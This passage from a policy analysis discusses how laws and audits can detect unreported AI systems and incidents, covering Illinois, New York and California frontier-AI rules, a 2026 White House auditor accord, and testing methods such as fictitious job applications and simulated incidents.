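Legislators can also penalise ignorance by starting a deadline when an organisation should have known about a problem. New York and Illinois do this in part, since their 72-hour deadlines can start once a developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. US medical device rules treat a manufacturer as aware of a problem once any of its employees is, so a complaints clerk who fails to pass on a report does not delay the deadline.

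A full "should have known" rule requires someone to decide what a reasonable organisation would have noticed, and hindsight makes most failures look obvious. The loan example suggests that such a rule suits providers better than small deployers. The small bank needed months of data to detect the gap, so it would be unfair to say it should have known in the first week. It would be reasonable to hold the provider to that standard if the banks had agreed to share their results.

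### Letting outsiders look

Auditors and researchers can find systems that an organisation has missed or hidden, and they depend less on its goodwill. But they are slow. GAO spent 23 months on its audit of the IRS, so audits this thorough can cover only a sample of organisations. A random sample would be best, because an organisation that keeps no records is otherwise unlikely to attract attention.

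Outside auditors also cannot make anyone act on their findings. In 2023, New York State's comptroller made three recommendations on New York City's use of AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that when the comptroller checked again, the city's technology office had only partly carried out each of them and had yet to set requirements for approving AI tools.

Regulators could send employers matched fictitious job applications that differ only in age. This would let them look for harm without knowing which AI an organisation uses, and it would cover the retailer that appears on no regulator's list. It would not prove that software caused any difference they found, and detecting a gap like the one in the loan example would take nearly a thousand applications for each age group. That is too many to send to one shop, but manageable for a recruitment product that hundreds of employers share.

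Staff often know that a system is missing long before an auditor does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers in Illinois will need an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries for directors. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

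The Illinois protections apply to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something odd. Illinois also lets members of the public report incidents. The authorities must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What the new audits will test

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

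Under the accord, auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, not just review documents. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. The objection is still sound, since an auditor that helped design a control has a reason to approve it.

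The order of the deadlines adds to the problem, because each company hires its auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. If those standards don't include a list of the agents the company runs internally, the auditor could approve every control without asking for such a list.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, though the developer can forbid copying and note-taking. The public will see a redacted report.

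The Illinois General Assembly covered the four capacities unevenly:

- **Incidents:** A developer's published safety framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must follow the framework, so the auditor has to check this. But the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, which the audit does not have to cover.
- **Systems in use:** The framework must address risks from the developer's internal use of its models. An auditor might therefore ask where the company uses them, but the Act does not mention an inventory.
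- **Model provenance and data reach:** The Act does not require the auditor to examine either one.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the responsible senior staff have real power. This assessment could reveal warnings that never reach anyone with authority. But the Act does not define "internal controls", so one auditor might watch how staff handle an alert while another reads the policy on alerts.

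An auditor can test a capacity by having the organisation use it. To test incident detection, the auditor could secretly plant 20 harmless simulated incidents and count how many the organisation notices. If it noticed 12, its detection rate for incidents of that kind would be 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 36% to 81%. This estimate is imprecise, but it is much better evidence of the capacity than a written procedure.

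Neither the accord nor the Illinois law requires such a test, and neither applies to the hospitals, banks and employers that merely use AI. A useful test for a small employer could take one afternoon. The auditor would ask one department to list its AI tools, then compare the list with the permissions on the department's work accounts.
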